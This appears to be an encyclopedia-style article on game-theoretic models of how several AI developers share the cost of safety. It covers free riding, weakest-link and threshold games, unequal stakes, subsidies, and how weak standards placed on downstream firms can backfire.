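# Cooperation in multi-developer investment games for AI safety

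## Safety as a cost shared by several developers

A multi-developer investment game is a mathematical model of a choice that several developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face at once, namely how much each should give up to make the technology less dangerous. These models belong to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The players are the developers, which can be companies or states, and each sets its own spending on safety. A developer's contribution can be money, computing power, staff time or delay. Each contribution lowers a danger to all the developers, so each developer benefits when the others contribute.

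David Hume described this difficulty in 1739, writing that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each "would lay the whole burden on others". Economists call this free riding: benefiting from others' contributions while giving less or nothing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that produce the temptation to free ride: a member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a contribution costs the member more than it brings back to that member, and the member's choice has little effect on what the others do. With only a handful of developers at the frontier, the last condition may well not hold, since a rival can notice a cut in safety spending and respond. The temptation can also do harm when nobody free rides, because if no developer pays for safety, there are no contributions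 to benefit from and everyone is worse off than if all had paid.

### What developers give up

Computing power is the clearest example of what developers give up for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a developer divides its chips among capability research (training stronger models), safety research and paying customers. It assumes a reference split of 50 percent for capability, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, figures that do not come from any company's accounts. Under this split, doubling the safety share would take another 5 percent of all chips away from customers or capability research.

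Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list other kinds of cost in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A developer pays for data collection, testing and research into social effects. It may accept a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a speed limit, or refuse lucrative work, such as a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties. Testing also takes time, which hurts a developer if finishing first brings an advantage. They concede that this advantage may be small, because latecomers to a market can copy the leader's research and often do better.

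Other industries bear such costs without abandoning safety. Askell and her co-authors argue that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, keep testing their products because customers, courts and regulators make unsafe ones expensive for the firm that sells them. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot tell how risky a neural network is by inspecting it, and the developer may not know either. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, which limits how much the threat of a lawsuit can deter developers. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country.

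Unsafe products can also harm people who did not buy them. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as buyers. Economists call such harm to third parties a negative externality, and a firm that does not pay for it has too little reason to prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI and adds that companies have even less reason to act when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

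Askell and her co-authors mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this but use it as a worst case, because the other motives of the people who run and staff these companies usually favour caution. The games in this literature mostly rely on a similar simplification, which matters when interpreting their more pessimistic results.

### Which parts of safety are public goods

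A public good is one that everyone can benefit from, whether or not they paid, and that one person's use does not diminish. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues compare public goods with goods that have only one of these properties or neither. An oil reserve has neither, so it is a private good. A satellite network can serve another user without reducing service to the rest, but its owner can exclude people. It is hard to keep boats away from the ocean's fish stocks, but every catch leaves fewer fish. A stable climate has both properties, so it is a public good.

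"AI safety" covers activities that fall in different places on this scale.

Published research comes closest to a pure public good. A method for detecting deception in a model is not used up when a second developer uses it, and its author cannot take it back once it is published. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, adds that such research has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, which is the usual argument for public grants. The same reasoning applies to tests of AI systems. In the model of *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), whoever builds a sound test captures only a fraction of its value to society and therefore invests less than would be best for society.

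However, Blomquist and her colleagues point out that the inputs to research, such as chips, funding and skilled people, are ordinary scarce goods. A developer can also keep a result secret for a while. The most difficult case they raise is research that improves both safety and capability. Incident reporting, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content are fairly easy to separate from capability, unlike work on reliability or on using AI to supervise other AI. A state that publishes work of this second kind may strengthen a rival, so its reluctance to share is not necessarily free riding.

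A safeguard on a developer's own model is only partly a public good. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Suppose the firms are travel agencies and the model sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. All the agencies benefit if the provider trains the model to stop, but if one agency does the training on its own data, only that agency benefits. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little, because the access fees do not pay it for the whole gain. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. A plausible reason is that a safer product lowers an agency's costs and so wins it sales from its rivals, which add to its own profit but not to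 the industry's. Under-investment is therefore not universal. However, Tsoy's model covers everyday errors whose cost falls on the firm that makes them, and does not include catastrophes.

Developers can also contribute to safety through restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes goods that people produce by pooling resources, such as a common defence, from goods that they produce by holding back, such as clean air. A developer that delays a dangerous training run is holding back, and if the danger is a catastrophe, the delay protects every rival and bystander equally. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) writes that each developer gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard its speed adds. With five developers of equal size, each would take into account only about a fifth of the damage its haste does to the group. Gan treats the prize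 for being first as a separate force, and it should stay separate because a developer with no interest in winning would still take only that fifth into account.

Calling safety a public good also has political effects, some of which worry Blomquist and her co-authors. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may find it easier to avoid theirs. Companies that expect to have to give away their safety research may do less of it. Countries without a frontier industry may see common safety rules as an obstacle to their own development. These objections don't refute the economic argument, but they count against concluding that everyone should pay alike because everyone benefits.

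### Five developers and a common fund

The standard model of the problem is the linear public goods game. Five developers hold 10 units each and decide, without seeing one another's choices, how much to put into a common fund. The fund doubles whatever it receives and pays the result out in five equal shares. If developer *i* contributes *c* and the total contribution is *C*, its payoff is

payoff = 10 − *c* + 0.4 × *C*

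The 0.4 is the multiplier, 2, divided by the number of developers, 5. Each unit a developer puts into the fund produces 2 units for the group. That developer gets back 0.4, and the other four share the remaining 1.6.

If all five contribute everything, each ends with 20, compared with 10 if none contributes. If four contribute everything and one contributes nothing, each receives 16 from the fund, and the one that held back also keeps its original 10, so it ends with 26. A lone contributor ends with 4 while the rest end with 14. Whatever the others do, a contributor loses a net 0.6 for each unit it gives, so giving nothing is individually best.

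A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Here the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, which gives the players 50 units in total. The social optimum is the set of contributions that maximises the players' summed payoffs. Here it is for everybody to contribute everything, which gives them 100. The word "social" is slightly misleading because the sum covers only the players. Gan says so explicitly of his own model, where the best joint policy for the developers does not account for consumers and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe.

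With five developers, the trap exists only if the multiplier is between 1 and 5. Below 1, the fund returns less in total than developers put in, so nobody should contribute. Above 5, a developer gets back more than one unit for each unit it contributes, so self-interest is enough reason to contribute. Blomquist and her co-authors use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors whose own stake is so large that they provide a public good whatever others do, and suggest that great powers might be in this position for some parts of AI safety.

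A doubled fund split five ways is also a slightly odd public good, because adding a sixth developer shrinks everyone's share, as with money but not with knowledge. Under the splitting rule, ten developers would each get back only 0.2 per unit contributed, so the temptation to withhold grows with the group. If the good is non-rival and each unit is worth 0.4 to every developer regardless of group size, the temptation stays at 0.6 per unit, but the loss from not cooperating grows. Ten developers would have 40 each if they all contributed fully, against 10 each if none did. Arguments that cooperation must become harder as more developers enter often assume the splitting rule without mentioning it.

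Free riding does not always reduce contributions to zero. In the linear game, every unit contributed is worth the same, so players contribute either everything or nothing. Prajapati (2025), in *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory*, gives an example with diminishing returns, in which room-mates each divide 10 hours between reading and cleaning a shared room. With two room-mates, each cleans for 2 hours in equilibrium, though both would be better off if each cleaned for 3.3. With *n* people, each cleans for 10/(2*n* + 1) hours, so five people clean for about 0.9 hours each, while the best level remains 3.3. This is probably the more realistic picture for AI, so evidence of some safety spending does not rule out free riding.

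### How separate efforts combine

So far, the fund has added up the developers' contributions. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that the incentive to contribute changes when contributions combine in another way. The five-developer game can illustrate this if only the rule for combining contributions changes, so that each developer still ends with 20 when all give everything and 10 when none gives anything.

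Under a weakest-link rule, the lowest contribution sets the level of protection for all. If each developer receives twice the smallest contribution and the other four give 10, giving 10 is the best reply, since dropping to 9 saves one unit and loses two. If one of the others gives only 3, every unit above 3 is wasted. Any common level from 0 to 10 is therefore an equilibrium. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), which had language models play such a game in groups of ten, uses the payoff "twice the minimum effort minus your own effort" and lists zero effort as the equilibrium, but under that formula zero is only the worst of many equilibria. Which one a group reaches depends on what its members expect of each other. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) cites many experiments in which people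 mostly failed to reach the best equilibrium.

Conversely, in best shot only the largest contribution counts, and each developer receives twice that amount. In equilibrium, one developer gives 10 and ends with 20, while the other four give nothing and end with 30. This is also the social optimum, because a second contribution would add nothing. The developers still have reason to disagree about which of them should contribute.

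Blomquist and her co-authors match the rules to parts of AI safety. Shared standards for safety assessment need effort from many parties, as phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals did. Monitoring is a weakest-link task if an unsafe system endangers everyone, wherever it is built. A breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) would be a best shot, since others could then adopt it.

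Even when one developer's failure would be a catastrophe for all, safety work by developers other than the most careless one can still matter, contrary to a strict weakest-link rule. Suppose each of five developers independently runs its own chance of causing the disaster. The chance that all goes well is then the product of their separate chances of avoiding it. With four developers at 90 percent and one at 50, that is about 33 percent. Raising the careless developer to 90 percent increases it to 59 percent, by far the biggest single improvement. Raising one of the careful four to 100 percent instead increases it to 36 percent, while under a strict weakest-link rule that effort would not have helped at all. A careful developer with careless rivals therefore has less reason to spend more on safety, but still has some.

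### A target that must be met

Under a fourth rule, contributions avert the loss only if their total, or the number of contributors, reaches a threshold. When missing the threshold brings a shared loss with a known probability, the model is a collective-risk game. It suits cases where partial efforts achieve little, such as a pause that fails unless it covers most of the world's computing power.

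In an example game, five developers start with 10 units each and share a contribution target of 25. Contributions are not refunded, even if the group misses the target. If the total reaches 25, each developer keeps what it has left. If it falls short, there is a probability *r* that all five lose everything.

Suppose each of the five developers plans to give 5 units, which meets the target exactly and leaves each with 5. A developer that backs out does best to give nothing, because any shortfall misses the target and a smaller contribution would be wasted. It then holds 10 units and keeps them with probability 1 − *r*, for an expected 10 × (1 − *r*). Staying in is at least as good when 5 ≥ 10 × (1 − *r*), or when *r* is at least 0.5. Below 0.5, each developer does better by backing out, so the plan fails. The group is also better off without the plan in that case, because five developers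 who gave nothing would expect to keep more than the 25 units they would have left if it succeeded.

Giving nothing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk. A single developer has 10 units and cannot reach 25 alone, so if it expects the others to give nothing, contributing only leaves it with less. At *r* = 0.9, each developer ends with 5 units if the group cooperates and an expected 1 unit if nobody gives, but no developer can move the group to the better outcome alone.

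Whether a developer should give its 5 depends on how likely it thinks the others are to give theirs. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that all four others will give 5, and suppose that the target is out of reach otherwise. Giving 5 is then worthwhile if *p* is at least (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is about 11 percent at *r* = 0.9 and 67 percent at *r* = 0.6. If the other four decide independently, a *p* of 67 percent requires each of them to be about 90 percent likely to give. Cooperation can therefore fail under a moderate danger when it would succeed under a severe one, even though all five developers would be better off meeting the target in both cases.

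Some developers can free ride even when the group succeeds. At *r* = 0.9, three developers could give 8⅓ units each while the other two give nothing and each keep all 10 units. Each contributor keeps 1⅔ units, more than the expected 1 unit it would have after pulling out, so this too is an equilibrium.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

These situations are named after three small games. In each game, two players either cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses letters for the four possible payoffs: *R*, the reward when both cooperate; *P*, the punishment when both defect; *T*, the temptation, for a player that defects while the other cooperates; and *S*, the sucker's payoff, for a player that cooperates while the other defects.

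In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In a stag hunt, *R* > *T* ≥ *P* > *S*. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other will do. In chicken, *T* > *R* > *S* > *P*. Each player would rather the other gave way, but joint defection is the worst result for both. The textbook *Social Dilemmas* illustrates chicken with parents asked to bring refreshments to a school party. Each parent would most like somebody else to do it, would next prefer to share the work, and would do all of it rather than have no party.

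The five-developer games fit this scheme if the other four developers act together. Giving means contributing 5 units in the threshold game and 10 in the other rows.

| Rule | Others give, this developer does not (*T*) | All give (*R*) | None gives (*P*) | This developer gives alone (*S*) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26 | 20 | 10 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Weakest link | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | Stag hunt |
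| Threshold, *r* = 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | Stag hunt |
| Best shot | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | Chicken, with *R* and *S* tied |

Askell and her co-authors use the same four payoffs to ask what would make cooperation rational. If *p* is the chance that the other side cooperates, a developer should cooperate when *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* is greater than *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. They derive five factors that favor cooperation: high trust (a larger *p*), shared upside (a larger *R*), low exposure (a larger *S*), low advantage (a smaller *T*) and shared downside (a smaller *P*). Liability law, for instance, lowers *T* by making it less profitable to get ahead on an unsafe product. They use "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of safety, so companies that cooperate can still compete over everything else.

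Applying the inequality to the numbers in the table shows that the factors are far from interchangeable. Under the sum rule, a contributor is 6 units worse off at every value of *p*, so trust alone doesn't help and the payoffs have to change. Under the weakest-link rule, a developer should contribute once *p* passes one half, so a credible promise or an inspection might be enough. Under the best-shot rule, it should contribute only if *p* is below one half, so the more it trusts the others to contribute, the less reason it has to contribute itself. Askell and her co-authors acknowledge this exception for games of this shape. They also note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt, but the reverse does not hold.

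Much of the disagreement about AI safety policy is about which of these games developers are playing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that the answer can depend on the size of the risk. In its model of two firms facing a common risk of disaster, the firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria.

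### What kinds of evidence there are

The equilibrium theory used so far derives what follows from a given set of payoffs, but it cannot establish that developers have those payoffs, and it often leaves open which of several equilibria to expect. Evolutionary models address the choice between equilibria by letting players copy whoever earns more, though the results depend on the copying rule the modeller chooses. Experiments replace assumed behaviour with observed behaviour. *Economic Games* (Milinski, 2026) describes such games as a way to study individual decisions when the interests of the person and the group conflict. They are good at isolating one cause at a time, but a volunteer playing for small sums is in a very different position from a company's board. Researchers can run the same games on language models cheaply and in great numbers. The results bear most directly on AI systems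 that make decisions themselves, and are weak evidence about people because the models' training text probably included these well-known games. The record of what developers and states have paid and promised covers the right players and real stakes, but it lacks a comparison, because nobody can observe how much a company would have spent on safety had its rivals behaved differently.

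## Who pays when developers have unequal costs, benefits and roles

The developers in the games so far were identical, apart from the careless one, but real developers differ. A company with a large business has more to lose in a disaster than a start-up, and one with an experienced safety team gets more from each unit it spends. These differences, which economists call heterogeneity, affect who pays and how much the group contributes in total. The effect depends on how the cost of safety work rises as a developer does more of it.

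### One payer or several

Suppose three developers make contributions that add up to a total *G*. Each has a stake *v*, which measures how much it values safety, and the three stakes are 3, 2 and 1. A developer's own contribution is *g*. In a flat-cost game, every unit costs the developer the same, while extra safety becomes less valuable as the total grows:

payoff = *v* × 2√*G* − *g*

When the total is *G*, one more unit of safety is worth *v*/√*G* to a developer with stake *v* and costs it 1, so the developer wants the total to reach *v*². The developer with a stake of 3 wants a total of 9, and the other two, with stakes of 2 and 1, want 4 and 1. Once the developer with the highest stake has paid for 9 units, the other two have more safety than they would have bought for themselves, so they contribute nothing. The social optimum is a total of 36, where the combined value of one more unit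 to all three developers, 6/√*G*, equals its cost.

In a rising-cost game, each unit costs a developer more than its previous one, while every unit brings the same benefit:

payoff = *v* × *G* − *g*²/2

Here the next unit costs a developer about *g* and is worth *v* to it, so each contributes an amount equal to its stake. They contribute 3, 2 and 1, or 6 in total. Since a unit is worth 6 to the three developers together, the social optimum is for each to contribute 6, or 18 in total.

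| | Stake 3 | Stake 2 | Stake 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat cost: contributions in equilibrium | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Flat cost: payoffs in equilibrium | 9 | 12 | 6 | 27 |
| Rising cost: contributions in equilibrium | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Rising cost: payoffs in equilibrium | 13.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 29 |
| Rising cost: payoffs at the social optimum | 36 | 18 | 0 | 54 |

One developer bears the cost in the flat-cost game because all three face the same price per unit and the value of the next unit depends only on the total. Developers with different stakes want different totals, so the one that wants the most keeps paying after the others have stopped. When each extra unit costs a developer more than its last, the first unit is almost free, so even the developer with the lowest stake has a reason to start. The developer with the highest stake stops at 3 units because its next unit would be too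 expensive.

The two games also have different benefits, but this difference doesn't explain why the burden is shared. If the benefit is *v* × 2√*G* and the cost is *g*²/2, all three developers still contribute (about 1.65, 1.10 and 0.55).

Both kinds of cost probably occur in AI. A company that funds outside research can buy each additional unit at roughly the market price, so its cost per unit is nearly flat. Checking its own training runs gets harder once its staff have made the easy improvements. If so, we would expect a few large funders of shared research and at least a little in-house safety work at every developer.

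Unequal costs have much the same effect as unequal stakes. If a developer pays *k* per unit in the flat-cost game, it wants a total of (*v*/*k*)². Suppose the developer with a stake of 3 pays 3 per unit, while the others still pay 1. It then wants a total of just 1, so the developer with a stake of 2 pays for the whole investment, which totals 4. The developer that cares most about safety free rides on one that cares less but can do the work more cheaply.

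Inequality can raise the total. If all three developers had a stake of 2, the stakes would still add up to 6, but they would produce 4 units in the flat-cost game instead of 9. In the rising-cost game, the total would be 6 either way.

### Olson's claim about large and small players

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small members of a group tend to exploit large ones, even without intending to. Once a large member has paid for as much of a public good as it wants, the small members have little reason to add anything.

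The flat-cost game is an extreme example. The developer with a stake of 2 gets a payoff of 12, while the developer with a stake of 3, which values safety more, gets only 9. In the game with rising costs, the effect is weaker but remains. The developer with the highest stake spends 25 percent of its benefit on safety, compared with about 17 percent and 8 percent for the other two, though it is still the best off.

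Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied the idea to NATO in 1966 and found that larger members tended to spend a larger share of their national income on defence. But a large country's army also serves its own purposes, so the gap was not necessarily all due to smaller members exploiting larger ones. The same caution applies to a leading AI company whose safety spending also makes its products more reliable.

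The rising-cost game also shows why a developer with a small stake may refuse a deal that would help the group. At the social optimum, each of the three developers contributes 6 units, and the developer with a stake of 1 gets a payoff of 0, compared with 5.5 without an agreement. The others would have to compensate it before it agreed.

### When moving money between developers changes nothing

Under certain conditions, a government that shifts resources from one developer to another will not change total safety spending. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian proved this result, called the neutrality theorem, in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986).

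Suppose two developers have 12 and 9 units of resources. Each keeps some for its own business and contributes the rest, and its payoff is what it keeps multiplied by the total contribution *G*. A developer does best when the amount it keeps equals *G*. In equilibrium, the richer developer therefore contributes 5 and the poorer one contributes 2, so *G* is 7 and each keeps 7.

If the government now moves 2 units from the richer developer to the poorer one, the first holds 10 and the second holds 11. The first cuts its contribution from 5 to 3 and the second raises its contribution from 2 to 4, which undoes the transfer. Contributions still total 7, and each developer still keeps 7.

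Direct public spending can fail in the same way. If the government taxes each developer 1 unit and puts the 2 units into the same safety fund, each developer contributes 1 unit less and the total remains 7.

Several conditions have to hold. The transfer must be between developers that already contribute, and none can lose more than it was contributing. Contributions must simply add up, and a unit of money must buy the same amount of safety whoever spends it. Developers must care only about the total contributed and what they keep. A company that gains customers or staff from being seen to pay for safety does not meet this last condition, because another company's contribution cannot fully replace its own.

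A transfer that exceeds the size limit can change the total contribution. If the government takes 3 units from the poorer developer, which was contributing only 2, the two developers hold 15 and 6. The poorer developer stops contributing, and the richer one raises its contribution to 7.5. The total rises because resources moved from a developer that had stopped contributing at the margin to one that still contributes. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed more generally that the total rises when the existing contributors gain wealth as a group. A transfer from contributors to developers that contribute nothing lowers the total.

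The theorem applies to unconditional transfers of money. A subsidy that makes each unit of safety cheaper changes the developer's incentive to buy more, so the theorem is no reason to expect such a subsidy to fail.

### How identical developers can end up with unequal burdens

Developers with identical stakes and cost functions can still bear unequal burdens. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) analyse a game in which two identical players protect a shared system. Each chooses the probability *x* that its protective measure will work, and the system is safe if at least one measure works. Each player values a safe system at *V* and bears a cost of *cx*²/2 for its measure.

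A player's best choice is *V*/*c* times the probability that the other's measure fails, up to a maximum of 1. When *V* is less than *c*, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose *V*/(*V* + *c*). When *V* is greater than *c*, there are two other equilibria, in which one player chooses 1 and the other 0.

With *V* = 2 and *c* = 1, both players can choose two-thirds, which makes the system safe with a probability of about 89 percent and gives each a payoff of about 1.56. Alternatively, one player can guarantee safety and get a payoff of 1.5 while the other contributes nothing and gets 2. As under the best-shot rule, a second contribution would add nothing. The contributing player has no reason to stop, because the system would then be unprotected.

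The equal split is also unstable in this example. If one player drops from two-thirds to 0.6, the other's best reply is 0.8. The first player's best reply to that is 0.4. The second then replies with 1, and the first invests nothing. A small difference at the start can therefore decide which of two identical developers does all the investing. Costs rise in this game too, so rising costs alone do not guarantee that developers share the work. They may not share it if one developer's effort can make another's nearly worthless.

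The division is unfair, but with these numbers it is also the social optimum. The pair gets 3.5 in total when one player guarantees safety, compared with about 3.1 at the equal split.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven use the game to ask whether players harm themselves by preparing for the worst. A player that assumes the other will do nothing chooses *V*/*c* (or 1, if that is lower). With *V* = 1 and *c* = 2, two pessimists each choose one-half, while players in equilibrium choose one-third. The pessimists each end up with 0.5, compared with about 0.44 in equilibrium, because they expect nothing from each other and so don't free ride. The advantage disappears when *V*/*c* exceeds about 0.78, since both players then spend too much on duplicate protection.

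### Which ways of dividing the bill are stable

Developers could also agree on a total investment and divide the cost. *Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?* (Angulo, 2026) studies which divisions are stable when any member can leave and still benefit from whatever remains of the public good. A member will stay only if its share of the cost is no larger than the value it places on what its departure would destroy.

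Angulo illustrates this with emergency radio relays. Everyone benefits from the largest set of connected relays, but only the operators of active relays share the running cost. Suppose each connected relay is worth 1 to each operator and eight relays form a ring. If one operator leaves, the other seven relays stay connected, so that operator loses only 1. No operator will therefore pay more than 1, and the group can cover at most 8.

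If the eight relays form a line, each of the two middle relays is worth much more, because if one leaves, only four of the others stay connected. From one end of the line to the other, the most each operator will pay is 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so together they can cover a bill of up to 20. If the bill is 18, each of the two middle operators has to pay at least 2, since the other seven will pay no more than 16. The operators at the ends don't have to pay anything.

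The line can raise more money than the ring because a departure does more damage to it. When a random operator leaves, an average of 5.5 relays stay connected in the line, compared with 7 in the ring. Even the line raises far less than the service is worth. If the eight operators are the only beneficiaries, the service is worth 64 to them in total, but they will pay at most 20 because each counts only what it would lose itself by leaving.

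The same test, applied to the three developers in the flat-cost game, shows that whether a division is stable depends on what the others do after one leaves. Suppose they agree to fund the optimal total of 36, and any departure would end the agreement and return the total to 9. The developers with stakes of 3, 2 and 1 would then pay up to 27, 12 and 6. These limits add up to 45, so many ways of dividing the 36 would keep all three in the agreement.

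More plausibly, if one developer left, the other two would keep cooperating and fund the total that is best for them jointly. They would fund 16 units without the developer with a stake of 2, and 25 without the developer with a stake of 1. Each of these developers would then lose much less by leaving, so they would pay no more than 8 and 2 respectively to stay. The developer with a stake of 3 would have to pay the remaining 26 and would end with 10, barely more than the 9 it had without an agreement. If it left instead, the other two would fund 9 units and it would end with 18. A threat to end the agreement if anyone left could keep everyone in, but the developers that carried it out would also hurt themselves.

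### Whom to subsidise

If the only problem is free riding, subsidies should go to the developer with the most at stake. Halving the price of safety for the developer with a stake of 3 raises the total in the flat-cost game from 9 to 36, which is the social optimum. Halving it for the developer with a stake of 2 raises the total to only 16, and the developer with a stake of 3 stops paying. Halving it for the developer with a stake of 1 has no effect. In the rising-cost game, the same three subsidies raise the total from 6 to 9, 8 and 7, respectively.

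This conclusion can change if developers also compete for a prize. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer with higher performance is more likely to win the prize, while safety spending lowers the chance of a disaster that would cancel the prize and harm every developer. The subsidy in this model makes all of a developer's computing power cheaper, so the developer can spend the savings on performance.

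The effect depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A 1 percent rise in a developer's performance lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by θ percent. Suppose both performance and safety grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. Doubling both amounts then raises a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by about 41 percent when θ is 0, leaves them unchanged when θ is 1, and lowers them by about 29 percent when θ is 2. For identical developers, cheaper computing power therefore improves safety when θ is below 1 and reduces it when θ is above 1.

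Which developer to subsidise also depends on what "safety-minded" means. It may mean that a disaster would hurt that developer more than its rival. In that case, Jensen and colleagues find that if either developer can cause the disaster and θ is low, subsidising the less worried one is better for safety. Subsidising the more worried developer puts its rival behind in the race, and the rival cuts corners to keep up. Subsidising the less worried developer relieves that pressure, and the more worried one gives up less safety in response than its rival would. At higher values of θ, either choice can be better, depending on the other parameters.

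A developer can also be safety-minded because it believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers' beliefs are far enough apart, it is better to subsidise the one that thinks safety is hard. A developer that thinks safety is easy will spend little on it even with cheaper computing power. If the beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidising the more cautious developer can reduce safety. The result also fails when either developer can cause the disaster.

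A similar choice arises when one developer is better at turning computing power into performance. If either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive one is less safe than subsidising the other when θ is low, and safer when θ is high. In the paper's example with a high θ, however, giving no subsidy is safest.

A very large subsidy to one developer works in all these cases, because the other can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to be careful. This assumes that the winner gains nothing from further performance. A developer that wanted to build stronger systems for their own sake might spend the money on performance instead of safety.

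Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the equilibrium for many combinations of parameters, mostly with two developers, and accepted a claim if it held at every point tested, without proving it algebraically. This is enough to show that helping the more careful developer can backfire, but the parameter values for real companies are unknown. The careful developers in their model also want to win, so the results do not apply to an organisation that cares only about safety.

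### A model provider and the firms that build on it

Developers can also differ in their roles. For example, a model provider and the downstream firms that build on its model can both invest in the safety of the same product, which raises the question of whom a regulator should hold to a minimum standard.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak safety standard that applies only to the downstream firm can make the final product less safe. In the simplest version of their model, a provider invests in the product's safety first, and one downstream firm then adds to it. The two share revenue equal to the final level of safety, and each pays a cost equal to the square of its own investment. This game is essentially the rising-cost game with shares of revenue in place of stakes.

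If the developers split revenue equally, each invests 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each earns about 0.19. If each invested 0.5, final safety would be 1 and each would earn 0.25. Both invest too little because each receives only half the revenue from its own investment.

Now suppose that a regulator requires the firm's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current level of 0.5. If the provider invests nothing, the firm has to raise safety from 0 to 0.49 by itself. This costs the firm about 0.240 and brings in 0.245 in revenue, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The provider's revenue drops from 0.25 to 0.245, but it no longer has any costs. It therefore stops investing, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

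Without the rule, the provider could not do this, because the firm would always add 0.25 and any cut by the provider would reduce the final product's safety, and its revenue, by the full amount. With the rule, the firm must make up nearly all of the cut. In Angulo's terms, the provider's withdrawal now destroys almost nothing, so the provider is no longer willing to pay.

The loss of 0.01 is small, but a weaker standard can reduce safety more. With an equal split, the provider stops investing whenever the standard is between 0.375 and 0.5, and the firm does just enough to comply. A standard just above 0.375 therefore reduces safety by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the standard has no effect because the provider would lose too much revenue by relying on it.

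In Laufer and colleagues' own calculation, the two companies also bargain over how to split the revenue once they know the rule. The same standard of 0.49 then leaves the provider with about 88 percent of the revenue and the firm with no profit, and safety again ends at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these quadratic costs, for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some standard below the unregulated level reduces safety. They find the same effect in simulations where the companies also invest in performance, for standards that are just below the unregulated level and fall mainly on the firm.

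A standard for both companies can work much better. If the regulator requires the provider to reach 0.5 and the final product to reach 1, each company earns 0.25, more than it earned without regulation. Both would have liked to make this deal themselves, but neither could trust the other to invest as agreed. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

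Tsoy models one provider and several competing firms, and does not find that minimum standards reduce safety investment. Each firm has a target level of safety that balances the cost of accidents against the cost of preventing them. If the provider's work falls short of the target, the firm makes up the difference. Suppose the target is 100 and the provider's work is worth 60, so the firm adds 40. A standard of 90 changes nothing, since the firm would go to 100 anyway. If the standard is 120, the firm adds 60, and the provider has no reason to cut its own investment.

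Tsoy says the results differ because the earlier model uses simple quadratic costs and does not model competition and bargaining directly. The most important difference seems to be when the companies bargain. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares before the provider invests. If the provider then leaves more work to the firm, the firm bears the extra cost and the provider's share stays the same. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. A firm that has to do more safety work gains less from using the provider's AI model and will pay less for it, so the provider loses income by leaving more of that work to the firm.

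Changing the bargain in the model of Laufer and colleagues supports this explanation. Suppose the companies keep the same quadratic costs but, after the provider has invested, negotiate a flat fee that divides the remaining gain equally. Without regulation, the provider invests 0.25 and the firm adds 0.5, for a final level of 0.75. If a regulator sets a standard of 0.74 and the provider stops investing, the firm has to supply the whole 0.74. That leaves only about 0.19 to divide, of which the provider receives 0.10. The provider keeps investing because it then earns almost 0.19, so the weak standard does no harm.

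The risk of backfiring therefore depends on whether the provider loses income when it passes safety work on to its customers. A long contract with a fixed share of revenue lets the provider avoid the cost, but it has to bear some of it if customers can negotiate or switch after testing the model. Companies probably use both arrangements, so a regulator that sets standards only for downstream firms would need to look at those firms' contracts with providers.

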